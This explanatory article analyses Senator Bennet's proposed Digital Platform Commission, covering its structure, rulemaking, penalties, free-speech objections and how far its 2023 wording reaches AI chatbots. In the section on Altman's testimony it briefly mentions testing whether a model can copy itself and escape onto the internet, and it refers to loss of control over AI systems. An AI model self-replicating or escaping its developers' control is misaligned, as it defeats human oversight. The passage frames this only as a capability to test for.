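# Senator Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act and Its Extension to AI

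## The 2022 bill and the case for a new regulator

The Digital Platform Commission Act is a proposed United States law that would create a federal agency to regulate digital platforms, such as social networks, search engines, online marketplaces and other services that connect users with other people or businesses. Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced it in May 2022 (the 2022 bill). He reintroduced it in May 2023 with Senator Peter Welch of Vermont, adding wording on artificial intelligence (the 2023 bill). In September 2026 the two senators published a version that would have the agency review the most capable AI models before release (the 2026 proposal). Congress has enacted none of them. The agency would have five members in all three versions, and the first two bills name it the Federal Digital Platform Commission (the Commission).

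### How federal regulators work

Congress often gives the job of regulating an industry to an independent commission, which has several members instead of a single head, fixed terms, a cap on how many members may come from one party, and some independence from the president. The usual model is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), created in 1914. Its five commissioners need Senate confirmation and, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), serve staggered seven-year terms. When Bennet wrote the 2022 bill, a president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. The ruling exposes the heads of most independent regulatory agencies to removal at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules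 Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

A commission can make rules or bring cases. It normally makes rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a draft, accepts comments from anyone, responds to the main objections and issues a final rule that binds every company within its scope. Companies can then challenge the rule in court. In a case, the commission investigates one company and brings a complaint over something the company has already done.

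The federal government has overseen platforms mostly through individual cases. The FTC polices "unfair or deceptive" business conduct. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Enhancing the FTC's Consumer Protection Authority to Regulate Social Media Companies* (2022) takes that phrase as its starting point. The FTC also enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, and both review large mergers. The Justice Department sued Google for monopolization in October 2020, and the FTC sued Facebook two months later. The FTC can write consumer protection rules too, but a 1975 statute adds procedural steps that slow the process.

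### From Feld's book to the Senate

Harold Feld, a senior vice president at the Washington consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, developed the proposal for a platform regulator in *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* (2019). He argued that platforms raise the same questions that the telephone and broadcasting once did: what companies owe to democratic debate, how to protect customers from new kinds of fraud, and what to do about an industry that tends toward monopoly. His remedies, mostly drawn from telecommunications law, included data portability (a user's right to take their data to a rival service), interconnection between competing networks, and breakups as a last resort.

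Feld also proposed measuring dominance by the "cost of exclusion", meaning what a person or business loses when a platform shuts them out. The 2022 bill includes a similar measure among its factors for designating platforms as "systemically important". Feld, though, was open to Congress either creating a new regulator or greatly enlarging an existing agency.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, from 2013 to 2017 and wrote the foreword to Feld's book, opposed giving the job to an existing agency. In August 2020 he published *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions* with Phil Verveer, a former FCC and Justice Department official, and Gene Kimmelman, a former president of Public Knowledge. They called for a new "Digital Platform Agency". They argued that an old agency keeps its precedents and habits as "muscle memory"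 even after Congress updates its statute, and that the FTC was already responsible for overseeing funeral homes, product labels and robocalls.

Wheeler and his co-authors also wanted the agency to identify a harm and hold companies responsible for avoiding it, without dictating how. A Code Council of industry and public representatives would draft codes of conduct, which the agency would approve and enforce. They cited as precedents fire and building codes, and the way the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the brokerage industry's own regulatory body.

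Much of this carried over into the 2022 bill, including the Code Council and its name. *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate* (Hendrix, 2022) quotes the bill's call for "a risk management regulatory approach". Bennet changed the number of commissioners from the three in the Wheeler group's design to five, and reduced the platforms' share of Council seats from half to a third.

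Supporters and critics of the bill have traced it to different sources. Public Knowledge credited Feld's book and advocacy by Kimmelman and its own staff. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist and a critic of the bill, told The Spectator that he suspected Wheeler was the source. Both are probably right, since Feld made the case for a sector-specific law and Wheeler's group gave the regulator its form. Others had also proposed new agencies. In a newspaper column opposing all such plans, Chilson listed a "Digital Authority" that scholars at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center had proposed and a 1,600-employee privacy agency that two California representatives wanted.

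Bennet introduced the 63-page bill, S. 4201, on May 12, 2022. Welch, then in the House, had been working on the idea separately. He had circulated a memo to colleagues in March 2021 proposing a technology agency (Zakrzewski, 2022, *Senator to introduce bill giving Big Tech its own federal watchdog*, Washington Post). He introduced a nearly identical bill, H.R. 7858, on May 19, 2022.

The Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022) includes endorsements from the proposal's designers: Wheeler, Verveer, and Feld on behalf of Public Knowledge. The Center for Humane Technology, the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton, and Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar at Georgetown University, also endorsed the bill. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was more guarded, calling the bill an important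 step and focusing on the discussion it would start.

Zakrzewski called the proposal a "long shot" in a Senate split 50-50, where Republicans had long been wary of new regulatory bodies. Neither bill gained a cosponsor. Bennet's died in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (2022). LegiScan shows that Welch's also died, after the House referred it to three committees. A bill lapses if Congress has not passed it by the end of its two-year term, so the sponsors had to start again when the term ended in January 2023.

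### Bennet's argument

In the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (2022), a one-page summary of the bill, Senator Michael Bennet's office argued that Congress had for years offered "narrow, reactive solutions after problems have arisen", and that the industry's speed and technical difficulty made Congress likely to continue doing so. According to the bill's findings, Congress had not passed a law that meaningfully regulated technology or telecommunications since 1996. A standing agency could write and revise rules without waiting for Congress to pass a new law each time.

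Bennet praised the FTC and the Justice Department for "admirable work" but thought them the wrong agencies to regulate digital platforms because they lacked technical staff, covered the whole economy, and took up problems one case at a time, after the damage was done. Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman had illustrated the slow pace with the government's antitrust complaint against American Express, which dated from October 2010 and was not settled by the Supreme Court until June 2018. Bennet made the point about expertise more bluntly on a podcast in June 2022, saying that without a new agency, regulators were "going to be totally outrun" (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *ICYMI*, 2022).

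Even perfect antitrust enforcement would not have satisfied Bennet, because many of the harms he named, such as disinformation, addictive design and the decline of local journalism, have little to do with competition. He told Zakrzewski that his concern came from foreign disinformation he had seen as a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee and from watching what social media did to his own children.

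In public, Bennet relied most on the historical argument that when an industry has grown powerful and complicated, Congress has created an expert regulator. His office cited the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which it traced to 1906 and Upton Sinclair's exposé of the meatpacking industry; the FCC, created in 1934; and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created after the 2008 financial crisis. These examples support specialized oversight better than they support Bennet's design. Only the FCC is a multi-member commission like the one he proposed. The FDA is part of a cabinet department and has one commissioner, and a single director runs the consumer bureau.

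### The objections

In *The Federal Digital Platform Commission Would Be a Big Mistake* (RealClearPolicy, 2022), Thomas Lenard of the Technology Policy Institute accepted that Congress had created such agencies but disputed that they had worked. The Interstate Commerce Commission stopped railroads from dropping unprofitable services until they faced bankruptcy, and it let trucking cartels keep prices high. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept air fares above competitive levels. Both agencies have since closed. Lenard also blamed the FCC, which still exists, for delaying mobile phone service by years.

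Lenard's worst cases involve agencies that controlled prices and services, whereas the rules that the 2022 bill singles out concern matters such as data portability and disclosure. The comparison is therefore loose, although the Commission's general rulemaking power would extend beyond those topics. His more specific complaint was that neither the Commission nor the Code Council would have to show that a rule's benefits exceeded its costs. The bill's nearest answer appears in the longer section-by-section summary, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, 2022), which says that an independent panel would assess the Commission after five years and advise Congress whether to keep it. That review would assess the agency as a whole, and only after its rules had taken effect.

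Other critics wanted more oversight but saw no need for a new body. Joel Thayer, president of the Digital Progress Institute and a former FCC employee, told The Spectator that he preferred bills giving existing agencies workable powers over particular markets, such as app stores. The NYU Stern center had recommended in February 2022 that Congress strengthen the FTC's consumer protection authority over social media. In the same month, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and four other Democrats introduced a bill to create a digital bureau inside the FTC. LegiScan's *Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022* (2022) records that this bill also died in committee.

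Lawrence Spiwak of the Phoenix Center, a policy institute skeptical of regulation, made the fullest version of this argument against Wheeler's plan a year before the bill. In *A Poor Case for a "Digital Platform Agency"*, Spiwak (2021) asked why the FTC could not do the new agency's work if its main task was to review codes that others had drafted. He suggested larger budgets for the FTC and the Justice Department. He also doubted that a new agency would attract better people, since presidents would pick its commissioners from the same pool of party favorites. Spiwak quotes and disputes Kimmelman's answer that the FTC had tried to convene industry codes and often failed because it lacked "a big stick".

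Bennet's reply, which he gave on the podcast, was that the existing agencies lack the expertise. That argument is weak on its own, because Congress can pay for engineers at the FTC as easily as anywhere else. MacCarthy, who endorsed the bill, gave a better reason in Brookings' *Congress eyes establishing a digital regulator* (2023). He argued that the FTC is a law enforcement agency for the whole economy, and that it would do neither job well if it also had to supervise one industry day to day. A platform regulator must also settle conflicts between policies. For example, a rule that makes Facebook open its network to rivals may help competition but expose users' data, and someone has to decide how much privacy to give up for more competition.

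Yet MacCarthy considered the FTC the natural choice among existing agencies and was willing to start there. He noted that the Commerce Department had authority over interstate communications for more than twenty years before the FCC took over, and that the SEC began as a bureau of the FTC. Congress could pass the new standards first, give them to the FTC and spin off a separate agency later. Read that way, the history Bennet invoked fits Trahan's approach about as well as Bennet's.

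A new agency could also duplicate the work of existing ones. Lenard's example was merger review. The Commission would advise the FTC and the Justice Department on acquisitions by systemically important platforms, and they could block a deal based on that advice even if it broke no antitrust law. Bennet's office answered the general concern by noting that the bill would require the Commission to sign agreements with the FTC, the FCC and the Justice Department on areas of shared jurisdiction, and would require the agencies to consult one another. Such agreements can prevent two investigations of the same conduct, but a merging company would still face a second and broader standard, as the sponsors intended. Public Knowledge went further and defended the overlap. Its *Digital Regulator Proposal Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) advised Congress to leave other agencies' powers intact as insurance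 against a regulator that fails to act or abuses its position.

Worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, crossed party lines. Chilson said the bill would in effect declare certain platforms "too big to fail" and then invite them to help write the rules. Spiwak predicted that the next disruptive start-up would never have a seat on a Code Council. He could also quote Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, who had written that a specialized agency would be more likely to fall under industry influence. Marshall Van Alstyne of Boston University liked the principle of more oversight but said in TechTarget's *Policymaker proposes commission to oversee digital platforms* that the industry could outspend nearly any public body. Praise for the idea from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did not calm these fears, nor did Mark Zuckerberg's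 statement to Welch at a 2021 hearing that an agency "could be very effective".

The sponsors' defense was the bill's structure. Platforms would fill six of the Council's eighteen seats, no code would bind anyone until the Commission approved it, and the Commission could bypass the Council and use ordinary rulemaking. Commissioners would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules. These provisions address the formal routes to capture but do less about the informal ones Van Alstyne had in mind, such as a company's larger staff and better information. The planned budget of $500 million a year by the fifth year would also be small compared with the resources of companies worth more than a trillion dollars.

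Another fear was that a president would capture the Commission. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, asked Bennet on Twitter how it would work if Donald Trump won again, a remark that appears in Silver's *Big Tech or Big Brother?*. Techdirt's *Everyone's Got Terrible Regulations For Internet Companies* argued that the FDA is a poor model because deciding what a social network recommends is a form of speech, and that a hostile administration could use the bill's language on "deceptive bias" in algorithms against platforms whose content it disliked. Feld told Zakrzewski that commissioners from both parties would make the agency more independent, that administrative procedure would slow it down, and that companies could sue under the First Amendment. The procedural and judicial checks remain, but bipartisan membership has lost much of its value as a safeguard since *Trump v.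 Slaughter*, because a president can now dismiss the other party's commissioners without giving a reason.

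## What the commission could do and which platforms it would single out

Bennet told the Senate in June 2023 that he and Welch were proposing "an FCC for digital platforms", according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *On Senate Floor, Bennet Makes the Case for a New Federal Body* (2023). The drafters borrowed heavily from the Communications Act of 1934, the FCC's founding statute. One passage still mentions a "licensee", although the Commission would not issue licenses. The 2022 and 2023 bills share most of their provisions, and most of the differences are additions in the later bill.

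### Members, money and staff

Under the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023), the president would appoint five commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, and name one as chair. Each would serve a five-year term and could stay on until a successor took office. No more than three could belong to the same party. Three would make a quorum, so the majority party's commissioners could conduct business without the other two. The bill does not stagger the terms, so if the Senate confirmed the first five commissioners together, their terms would expire together and one president could replace them all.

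Both bills would authorize $100 million for fiscal year 2023, rising in steps to $500 million a year from 2027 through 2032, for a total of $4.05 billion over ten years. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The sponsors left the schedule unchanged when they reintroduced the bill in May 2023, when little more than four months of fiscal year 2023 remained.

The Commission would prioritize hiring people with backgrounds in fields such as computer science and data science. It would also need a research office of at least 20 employees, which could award grants. A pilot program would let vetted nonprofit researchers study data that the Commission collected from platforms. The Commission could also train unpaid volunteers, such as software engineers, to look for violations.

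### Which platforms it would designate

The Commission would have jurisdiction over nearly every digital platform, which the bill defines as an online intermediary that connects users with each other, with sellers, or with the service itself. The bill exempts news organizations, companies whose online sales are a trivial part of their business, and small platforms, which the Small Business Administration would define within 180 days. The Commission could write rules for all other platforms, adjusted to their size and dominance. Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2023) gave addictive design features and harmful algorithms as examples of what those rules might address.

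A smaller group, the "systemically important digital platforms", would face additional rules and reporting. Section 10(b) sets four tests, and a platform must meet all of them:

1. It is open to the public on one side.
2. It has significant engagement among users, for example through groups or shared posts.
3. It does business mainly across state lines or internationally.
4. Its operations have significant nationwide economic, social or political impacts.

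The bill does not explain "on one side". The phrase probably refers to services with two kinds of customer, such as a social network that anyone can join but that earns its money from advertisers. Almost every large company would meet the third test.

Most of the Commission's discretion lies in the fourth test. The Commission would define "nationwide impacts" through notice-and-comment rulemaking, and the bill suggests five factors: the platform's power to shape the national spread of news, the harm a person would suffer from exclusion, market power, the number of daily users, and how far businesses depend on the platform to reach customers. The bill sets no numerical threshold for any of these, so one Commission might set the cutoff at ten million daily users and another at a hundred million.

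The second test fits social networks best. Blaze Media's *Democratic Sens. Bennet and Welch seek to create new federal agency* argued that Twitter and Meta would satisfy every criterion, which seems right. Google's search engine is a harder case because it steers readers to news and many businesses depend on it, but its users have little to do with one another. Amazon's marketplace has customer reviews, which may or may not amount to "significant engagement". The drafters probably wanted to include marketplaces, since they listed business users' dependence as a factor, but even a very large marketplace would escape designation if it failed the second test. AI chatbots raise the same difficulty.

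The bill is also inconsistent about whether designation is optional. Under section 10(a), the Commission "may" designate platforms, but under section 10(b), headed "Mandatory Criteria", it "shall" designate any platform that meets the tests. The sponsors' summary, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, 2023), repeats the inconsistency, while LegiList's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) uses only "may". Section 10(a) probably grants the power and section 10(b) determines when the Commission must use it, because otherwise "shall" would have no effect.

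The choice of verb would matter most if the Commission were reluctant to designate platforms. If designation is mandatory, a competitor or advocacy group could argue in court that the Commission had unlawfully failed to designate a company that plainly qualified. Even then, the Commission could avoid acting, because it would write the definition of nationwide impact, with no deadline, and could decline jurisdiction over a platform.

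### The rules it must consider and the one it must write

Once the Senate had confirmed three commissioners, the Commission would have 180 days to decide whether to make rules for designated platforms on these subjects:

- data portability and interoperability, meaning the ability of different systems to exchange and share data;
- fairness and transparency in recommendation systems and other algorithms, including the absence of "harmful, abusive, anticompetitive, or deceptive bias";
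- auditing, accountability and explainability of algorithms;
- disclosure of terms of service, including content moderation policies;
- regular public assessments of the risks from harmful content, and of what the platform is doing about them;
- disclosures that would allow oversight by the Commission, outside audits and independent research;
- access for people with disabilities.

The item on auditing algorithms is new in the 2023 bill. The later bill also specifies that risk assessments should consider harms from algorithms.

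Section 5(b) requires the Commission only to "determine whether" to make these rules, so it could reject every item on the list and still comply with the law. Commissioners might also have to vote before they know which companies the rules would bind. The Commission cannot designate any company until it defines nationwide impact, and the 180-day limit does not apply to that definition.

The 2023 bill also added an age-appropriate design code, which Axios (2023) compared to the codes in the United Kingdom and California. Within the same 180 days, the Commission would have to adopt a rule that sets design and privacy requirements and prohibits certain features and data practices. The Commission would choose which companies had to follow the code, and could include companies that are not systemically important. The bill doesn't specify which ages the code should protect or which features it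 should prohibit, so either a ban on autoplaying videos or a mild rule about default settings could satisfy it.

The deadline is tight, since the Commission would have only about six months to draft the code, take at least 45 days of public comment and issue the final rule. The companion provision on age verification is much looser, because the Commission would only have to "begin the process" of developing standards within 180 days, with no date set for finishing.

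### How a code would become a rule

Platforms would hold six of the Code Council's 18 seats, with at least three of those six going to designated platforms or their associations. Public-interest experts and technical experts would hold six seats each. The Commission's chair would appoint the members to staggered three-year terms, subject to the full Commission's approval. If the Council decides by simple majority, which the bill does not specify, the platforms would need four votes from the other groups to pass a recommendation.

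An association of online retailers that wanted a code on how marketplaces rank sellers' products would petition the Commission, which could start the process or refuse. The Commission would have the same discretion if the Council voted for a code, since under section 8(e) it "may" act on the vote but has no duty to. The summary from Senator Michael Bennet's office, however, describes the Council as able to start a code on its own.

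If the Commission agreed, the Council would take submissions from anyone interested, publish the record and draft a code if it thought one appropriate. It would have to vote on a recommendation between 180 and 360 days after the process started, and members who disagreed could attach their own views. The Commission would then accept public comments for 45 to 90 days. The comment period would therefore end between day 225 and day 450, after which the Commission could decide on the code.

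The bill sets no deadline for the Commission to adopt, reject or amend the code after the comment period. Senator Michael Bennet's office describes the 45 to 90 days as the period in which the Commission must decide, but the bill's text applies that period only to comments. The commissioners could therefore leave a code they disliked without a decision. If they adopted it, they would have to publish their reasons and issue a rule under the ordinary rulemaking statute. The bill does not make clear whether the earlier comment period would satisfy that statute or the Commission would have to hold a second one. The Commission would review each code at least every five years.

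Bennet wanted the Commission because Congress moves too slowly, but this procedure is also slow. If the Commission needed to act quickly, it would probably bypass the Council.

### Investigations, complaints and mergers

The Commission could "inquire into the management of the business" of any platform in its jurisdiction and obtain "full and complete information", including about data flows, from the platform and its affiliates. The White House budget office, which normally reviews federal agencies' requests for information, could not block these requests. Section 14 does not mention subpoenas, so the Commission would presumably have to ask a court for help if a company refused.

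Individuals, cities and state officials could file complaints, even if the platform had not harmed them directly. The platform would have to satisfy the complaint or answer it in writing. If it did not satisfy the complaint, the Commission would have to investigate. In cases about the lawfulness of a platform's practices, the Commission would have to issue an order within 180 days of the filing. This procedure comes from the Communications Act's rules for complaints against telephone companies. It could swamp the agency if applied to services with hundreds of millions of users, because the bill does not clearly allow the Commission to dismiss trivial complaints without examining them.

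People who claimed that a platform had damaged them could instead sue directly in federal district court to enforce the act or the Commission's rules. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. Both could do so even if the Commission chose not to enforce its rules.

The Commission's advisory role in mergers would build on the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, under which companies planning a large acquisition already notify the FTC and the Justice Department. If either party were a designated platform, the Commission would also receive the notice and could ask for more information. The two agencies would have to give its advice "substantial weight". The Commission would judge the deal against its own seven statutory purposes, which include competition and access to government services. To stop a merger, the agencies usually have to persuade a judge that it is illegal, and the bill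 does not explain how they would stop one that conflicted with one of those purposes but broke no antitrust law.

Welch's 2022 House bill went much further. It would have barred anyone from transferring control of any digital platform, designated or not, unless the Commission found that the transfer served the public interest or had exempted that class of platform by rule. Bennet's 2022 bill already had the advisory version, which he and Welch kept in 2023.

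### Penalties

If the Commission believed that a company had violated the act or was about to, it could order the company to stop or to compensate victims. For knowing violations, it could also impose civil penalties in whatever amount it considered enough to deter future violations. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offense. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), available in full in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, caps these penalties at 15 percent of the platform's global revenue in the previous year. A platform with $100 billion in revenue could owe up to $15 billion a year. Bennet's 2022 bill had the same cap, while Welch's House version had no such penalty.

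The bill defines a digital platform as an online service rather than the company that owns it, so companies with several services could dispute whether the service's revenue or the whole company's counts.

Designated platforms would face a separate penalty for filing an annual report late. It starts at $10,000 a day for 30 days, or $300,000 in total. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about a minute and a half. After 30 days, the Commission would choose an amount "for each subsequent day", which "may not exceed 1 percent" of the previous year's global revenue. It is unclear whether the 1 percent limits each day's penalty or the total, so the same company could face a maximum of either $1 billion a day or $1 billion altogether.

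The second reading makes more sense. Under the first, daily reading, a company 45 days late could owe $15 billion, as much as the annual maximum for knowing violations of the whole act. Still, a company's lawyers could not rule out the daily reading. Welch's 2022 House bill contains the same wording.

### Forbearance and appeals

Forbearance, a regulator's decision not to apply its authority, would take two forms. The Commission could give up jurisdiction over a platform or class of platforms based on size, revenue, market share or other attributes, and take it back later. A platform could also petition for relief from a particular rule. The Commission would have to seek public comment and explain its decision in writing. A petition not granted within 18 months, or 21 with an extension, would lapse. Under telecommunications law, by contrast, a company's forbearance petition succeeds if the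 FCC fails to deny it in time.

Anyone harmed by a decision or order could appeal to a federal court of appeals within 30 days, and the court could suspend the order while it considered the case. The sponsors' summary lists district courts as the venue for these appeals, which appears to be a mistake.

### The free-speech objection

Techdirt's free-speech objection to the 2022 bill was about recommendations, while conservative critics of the 2023 bill focused on the Code Council. Blaze Media attacked the council's "behavioral codes" and "disinformation" experts. It also quoted Harmeet Dhillon, a lawyer and former Republican National Committeewoman, who called the bill unconstitutional.

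Both terms appear in the bill, but they mean less than the article implied. The codes would govern the behavior of platforms, not of the people who post on them. Disinformation is one of several fields of expertise that could qualify someone for a public-interest seat, but the bill reserves no seat for it. The worry behind the criticism is better founded, because the bill's findings list disinformation and hate speech among the harms that justify creating the Commission, and the First Amendment protects most of both. A code that required platforms to show less of them would indirectly restrict lawful speech.

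MediaPost expected the 2022 bill to run into constitutional trouble for a similar reason. It quoted Daphne Keller, a scholar of platform regulation at Stanford Law School, who had written that laws on amplification algorithms would not be "automatically unconstitutional" but would face "major uphill battles". Keller took a firmer position later in *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech*, arguing that courts had been right to strike down laws that let the government set new rules for online speech, and that attempts to reach the same result through the FCC's authority have similar problems.

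In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a challenge to Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms moderate content. The Court did not decide whether either law could stand. It returned both cases to the lower courts because they had not considered the full range of services the laws might affect. But the majority explained that a platform makes protected expressive choices when it selects and arranges posts for its main feed under its own content standards, and that the government may not override those choices to produce what it regards as a better balance of views. TechFreedom (2025), a think tank critical of technology regulation, quoted the Court's description of such laws as attempts "to change the speech that will be displayed there". The majority left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior.

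*Moody* threatens some of the Commission's powers more than others. One of the Commission's statutory purposes is to promote a "marketplace of ideas with a diversity of views", which is close to the aim Texas gave for its law. A rule that pursued this aim by changing what appears in a feed would probably fail, and a ban on "deceptive bias" in recommendations would be hard to defend in court. Portability, disability access and merger review are safer because they need not depend on what anyone has posted. Disclosure rules fall between these groups because courts often let the government require factual disclosures, but a public assessment of "harmful content" would require a company to publish an opinion about which lawful speech is harmful.

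The bill's safeguards are mostly procedural. The Council cannot issue rules, the Commission must give reasons for accepting or rejecting a code, and courts can set aside the Commission's orders. The Communications Act goes further and expressly denies the FCC any power of censorship. The bill copies much else from that statute but has no equivalent provision. The sponsors would have given up little by adding one, and it would have answered part of the criticism.

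Court review would also do little about informal pressure. In 2025 the FTC, under chairman Andrew Ferguson, opened an inquiry into "potentially illegal" content moderation. Sullum (2025), in *The FTC's Probe Into 'Potentially Illegal' Content Moderation Is a Blatant Assault*, accused Ferguson of trying to override platforms' editorial judgments. TechFreedom warned that merely suggesting the agency might act signals to companies that they are not free to decide which views to carry. The Commission could open similar inquiries under its power to examine how platforms run their businesses. If an inquiry ended without a decision or order, the platform might have nothing to appeal.

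## The 2023 bill's extension to AI and the other agency plans of 2023 and 2024

Bennet and Welch introduced the 2023 bill on May 18, two days after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he supported a new agency for AI. Axios reported that the hearing had given Bennet's idea momentum. But the agency Altman described had little in common with the one the bill proposed.

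### Altman's testimony

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness which rules they would write. Altman's first choice was an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) led with this proposal. His other two proposals were tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and audits by outside experts.

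*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) also covers how Altman would decide which models need a license. He said the computing power used to train a model would be the easiest threshold, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as change people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for more powerful future systems and that the models of 2023 did not need it.

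Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, also supported an agency, and wanted AI systems to undergo a safety review before wide release, as drugs do at the FDA. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, did not think a new agency was necessary. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and rely on agencies that could start work immediately, though she softened her position when Senator Cory Booker pressed her.

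Welch announced at the hearing that he and Bennet would soon reintroduce their bill. He wanted one agency for social media and AI, and he compared AI to nuclear power: "You don't build an AI system without getting a license." The bill he co-sponsored two days later did not include a licensing requirement. Its text was probably finished before the hearing, so the hearing publicized the bill but did not shape it.

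Altman had also warned the senators against thinking of AI as a kind of social media. He called ChatGPT a "single player experience", in which one person uses a tool. The 2023 bill is hard to apply to that kind of service.

### What the new wording added

The 2022 bill already mentioned AI. Welch's House version, which is nearly identical to Bennet's, defines an "algorithmic process" as a computation, including one that uses machine learning, that determines "the order or manner" in which information reaches a user. This definition fits a news feed or a page of search results. Its list of examples ends with "automated decision making", but only as a way of choosing what people see.

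The 2023 bill adds two purposes to the definition of an algorithmic process, "making a decision" and "generating content". A system that screens job applicants or writes an essay would now count as an algorithmic process even if it ranks nothing. This expands the definition, although Akin's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes it as a clarification.

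The sponsors also added a phrase to the definition of a digital platform. Both versions cover goods and services that an online service offers directly to its users, and the 2023 bill specifies that these include "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes". This change is better described as a clarification, because a company that sells AI-written text was arguably already offering a service, though Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* reported it as an expansion.

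In 2023 the sponsors added a finding that generative AI "threatens to magnify the harms" the bill attributes to platforms, and they added discrimination to the list of those harms. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems, although Altman and Marcus had raised some of these dangers at the hearing. In his statement on the reintroduction, which Nextgov quotes, Welch called for "comprehensive oversight of social media companies" and did not mention AI.

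### How far the bill would reach

The Commission could regulate only digital platforms, so the broader definition of an algorithmic process would matter only for companies that run a platform. No agency or court has interpreted the definition of a platform, so any account of what it covers is an interpretation of the text.

The main difficulty is the word "and" in section 3(4), which defines a digital platform as an intermediary for interactions between users "and" for interactions between users and either outside sellers or the service itself. Read literally, this requires a service to host both kinds of interaction. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2023), from Senator Michael Bennet's office, uses "or" instead, which would make either kind enough. The mismatch predates the AI wording, since the office's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section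 Summary* (2022) made the same substitution.

The bill itself offers some support for reading "and" as "or". It would exempt companies with trivial online sales, such as a supermarket chain with a small web shop. Customers of such a shop rarely interact with one another, so under the literal reading most of these companies would not need an exemption. But the drafters wrote "or" one level down in the same list, between outside sellers and the service itself, which suggests that they chose "and" deliberately.

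The sponsors probably meant "or", but a company that wanted to avoid the Commission's oversight could reasonably argue otherwise. The Commission could not settle the matter by rule. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges have interpreted ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency.

A social network's recommendation system is the easy case. Users interact with one another and with advertisers, so the network is a platform on either reading, and ranking posts already counted as an algorithmic process under the 2022 bill. A large network would also pass the designation test that requires "significant engagement among users". The 2023 wording would mainly help the Commission with newer features, such as an AI assistant inside the network's app.

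A chatbot that people use one to one clearly uses an algorithmic process under the 2023 bill, because it generates answers. Whether it is also a digital platform depends on the disputed word. If the word should be "or", the chatbot qualifies because it offers users AI-generated content, but if it should be "and", the chatbot falls outside the bill because its users do not interact with each other. Under that second reading, a company could bring its chatbot within the bill by adding social features. OpenAI later added such features when it opened a store for customized chatbots and introduced group chats.

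Designation as a systemically important platform is a second obstacle, even if "and" is read as "or". A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users but little engagement among them would fail the test, so the rules for such platforms would not apply. The Commission could still use its general rulemaking power and could put the chatbot under the age-appropriate design code, which might matter more than designation for a service popular with teenagers.

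A developer might sell model access only to businesses. For example, a hospital software company might pay to send questions to the developer's model and show the answers in its own product. The bill's definition of an online service includes a "back-end online-support system", so the developer's service could meet that part of the test. But the bill does not define "user". If the software company is a user and "or" is the right reading, the developer might run a digital platform. On the literal reading, it would not. Designation seems very unlikely in either case.

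The Commission could reach some of these developers indirectly. It could demand information from a platform's affiliates, including an AI laboratory owned by a search company, but not from an independent laboratory that only supplied that company. To influence the independent laboratory, the Commission would have to write rules for the platform and leave the platform to demand changes from its supplier.

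The bill has no licensing system and does not require approval before release. A model still in training is not yet an online service, so the Commission would have nothing to regulate at that stage. The closest the Commission comes to pre-release approval is its power to issue orders against expected violations. If a rule already banned a feature in children's products, the Commission could try to stop a platform from launching that feature, but it could not hold back a model merely because nobody had tested it.

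### Three other plans

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act in July 2023. Like the Bennet-Welch bill, it would create a new commission for online platforms. It goes further on competition and privacy by banning specific conduct, such as a company favoring its own products, while the Bennet-Welch bill leaves most rules to its commission. The largest platforms would also need a license, which the commission could revoke for repeated and serious lawbreaking. Graham had told Altman that an agency should issue licenses for AI tools, but the license requirement in this bill depends on a platform's size.

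Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who ran the hearing at which Altman testified, focused on AI itself. In September 2023 they published a short framework, which AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces. Companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, a developer would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report serious incidents. The body could audit applicants and would keep a public database of models and failures. The framework would also let people harmed by AI sue.

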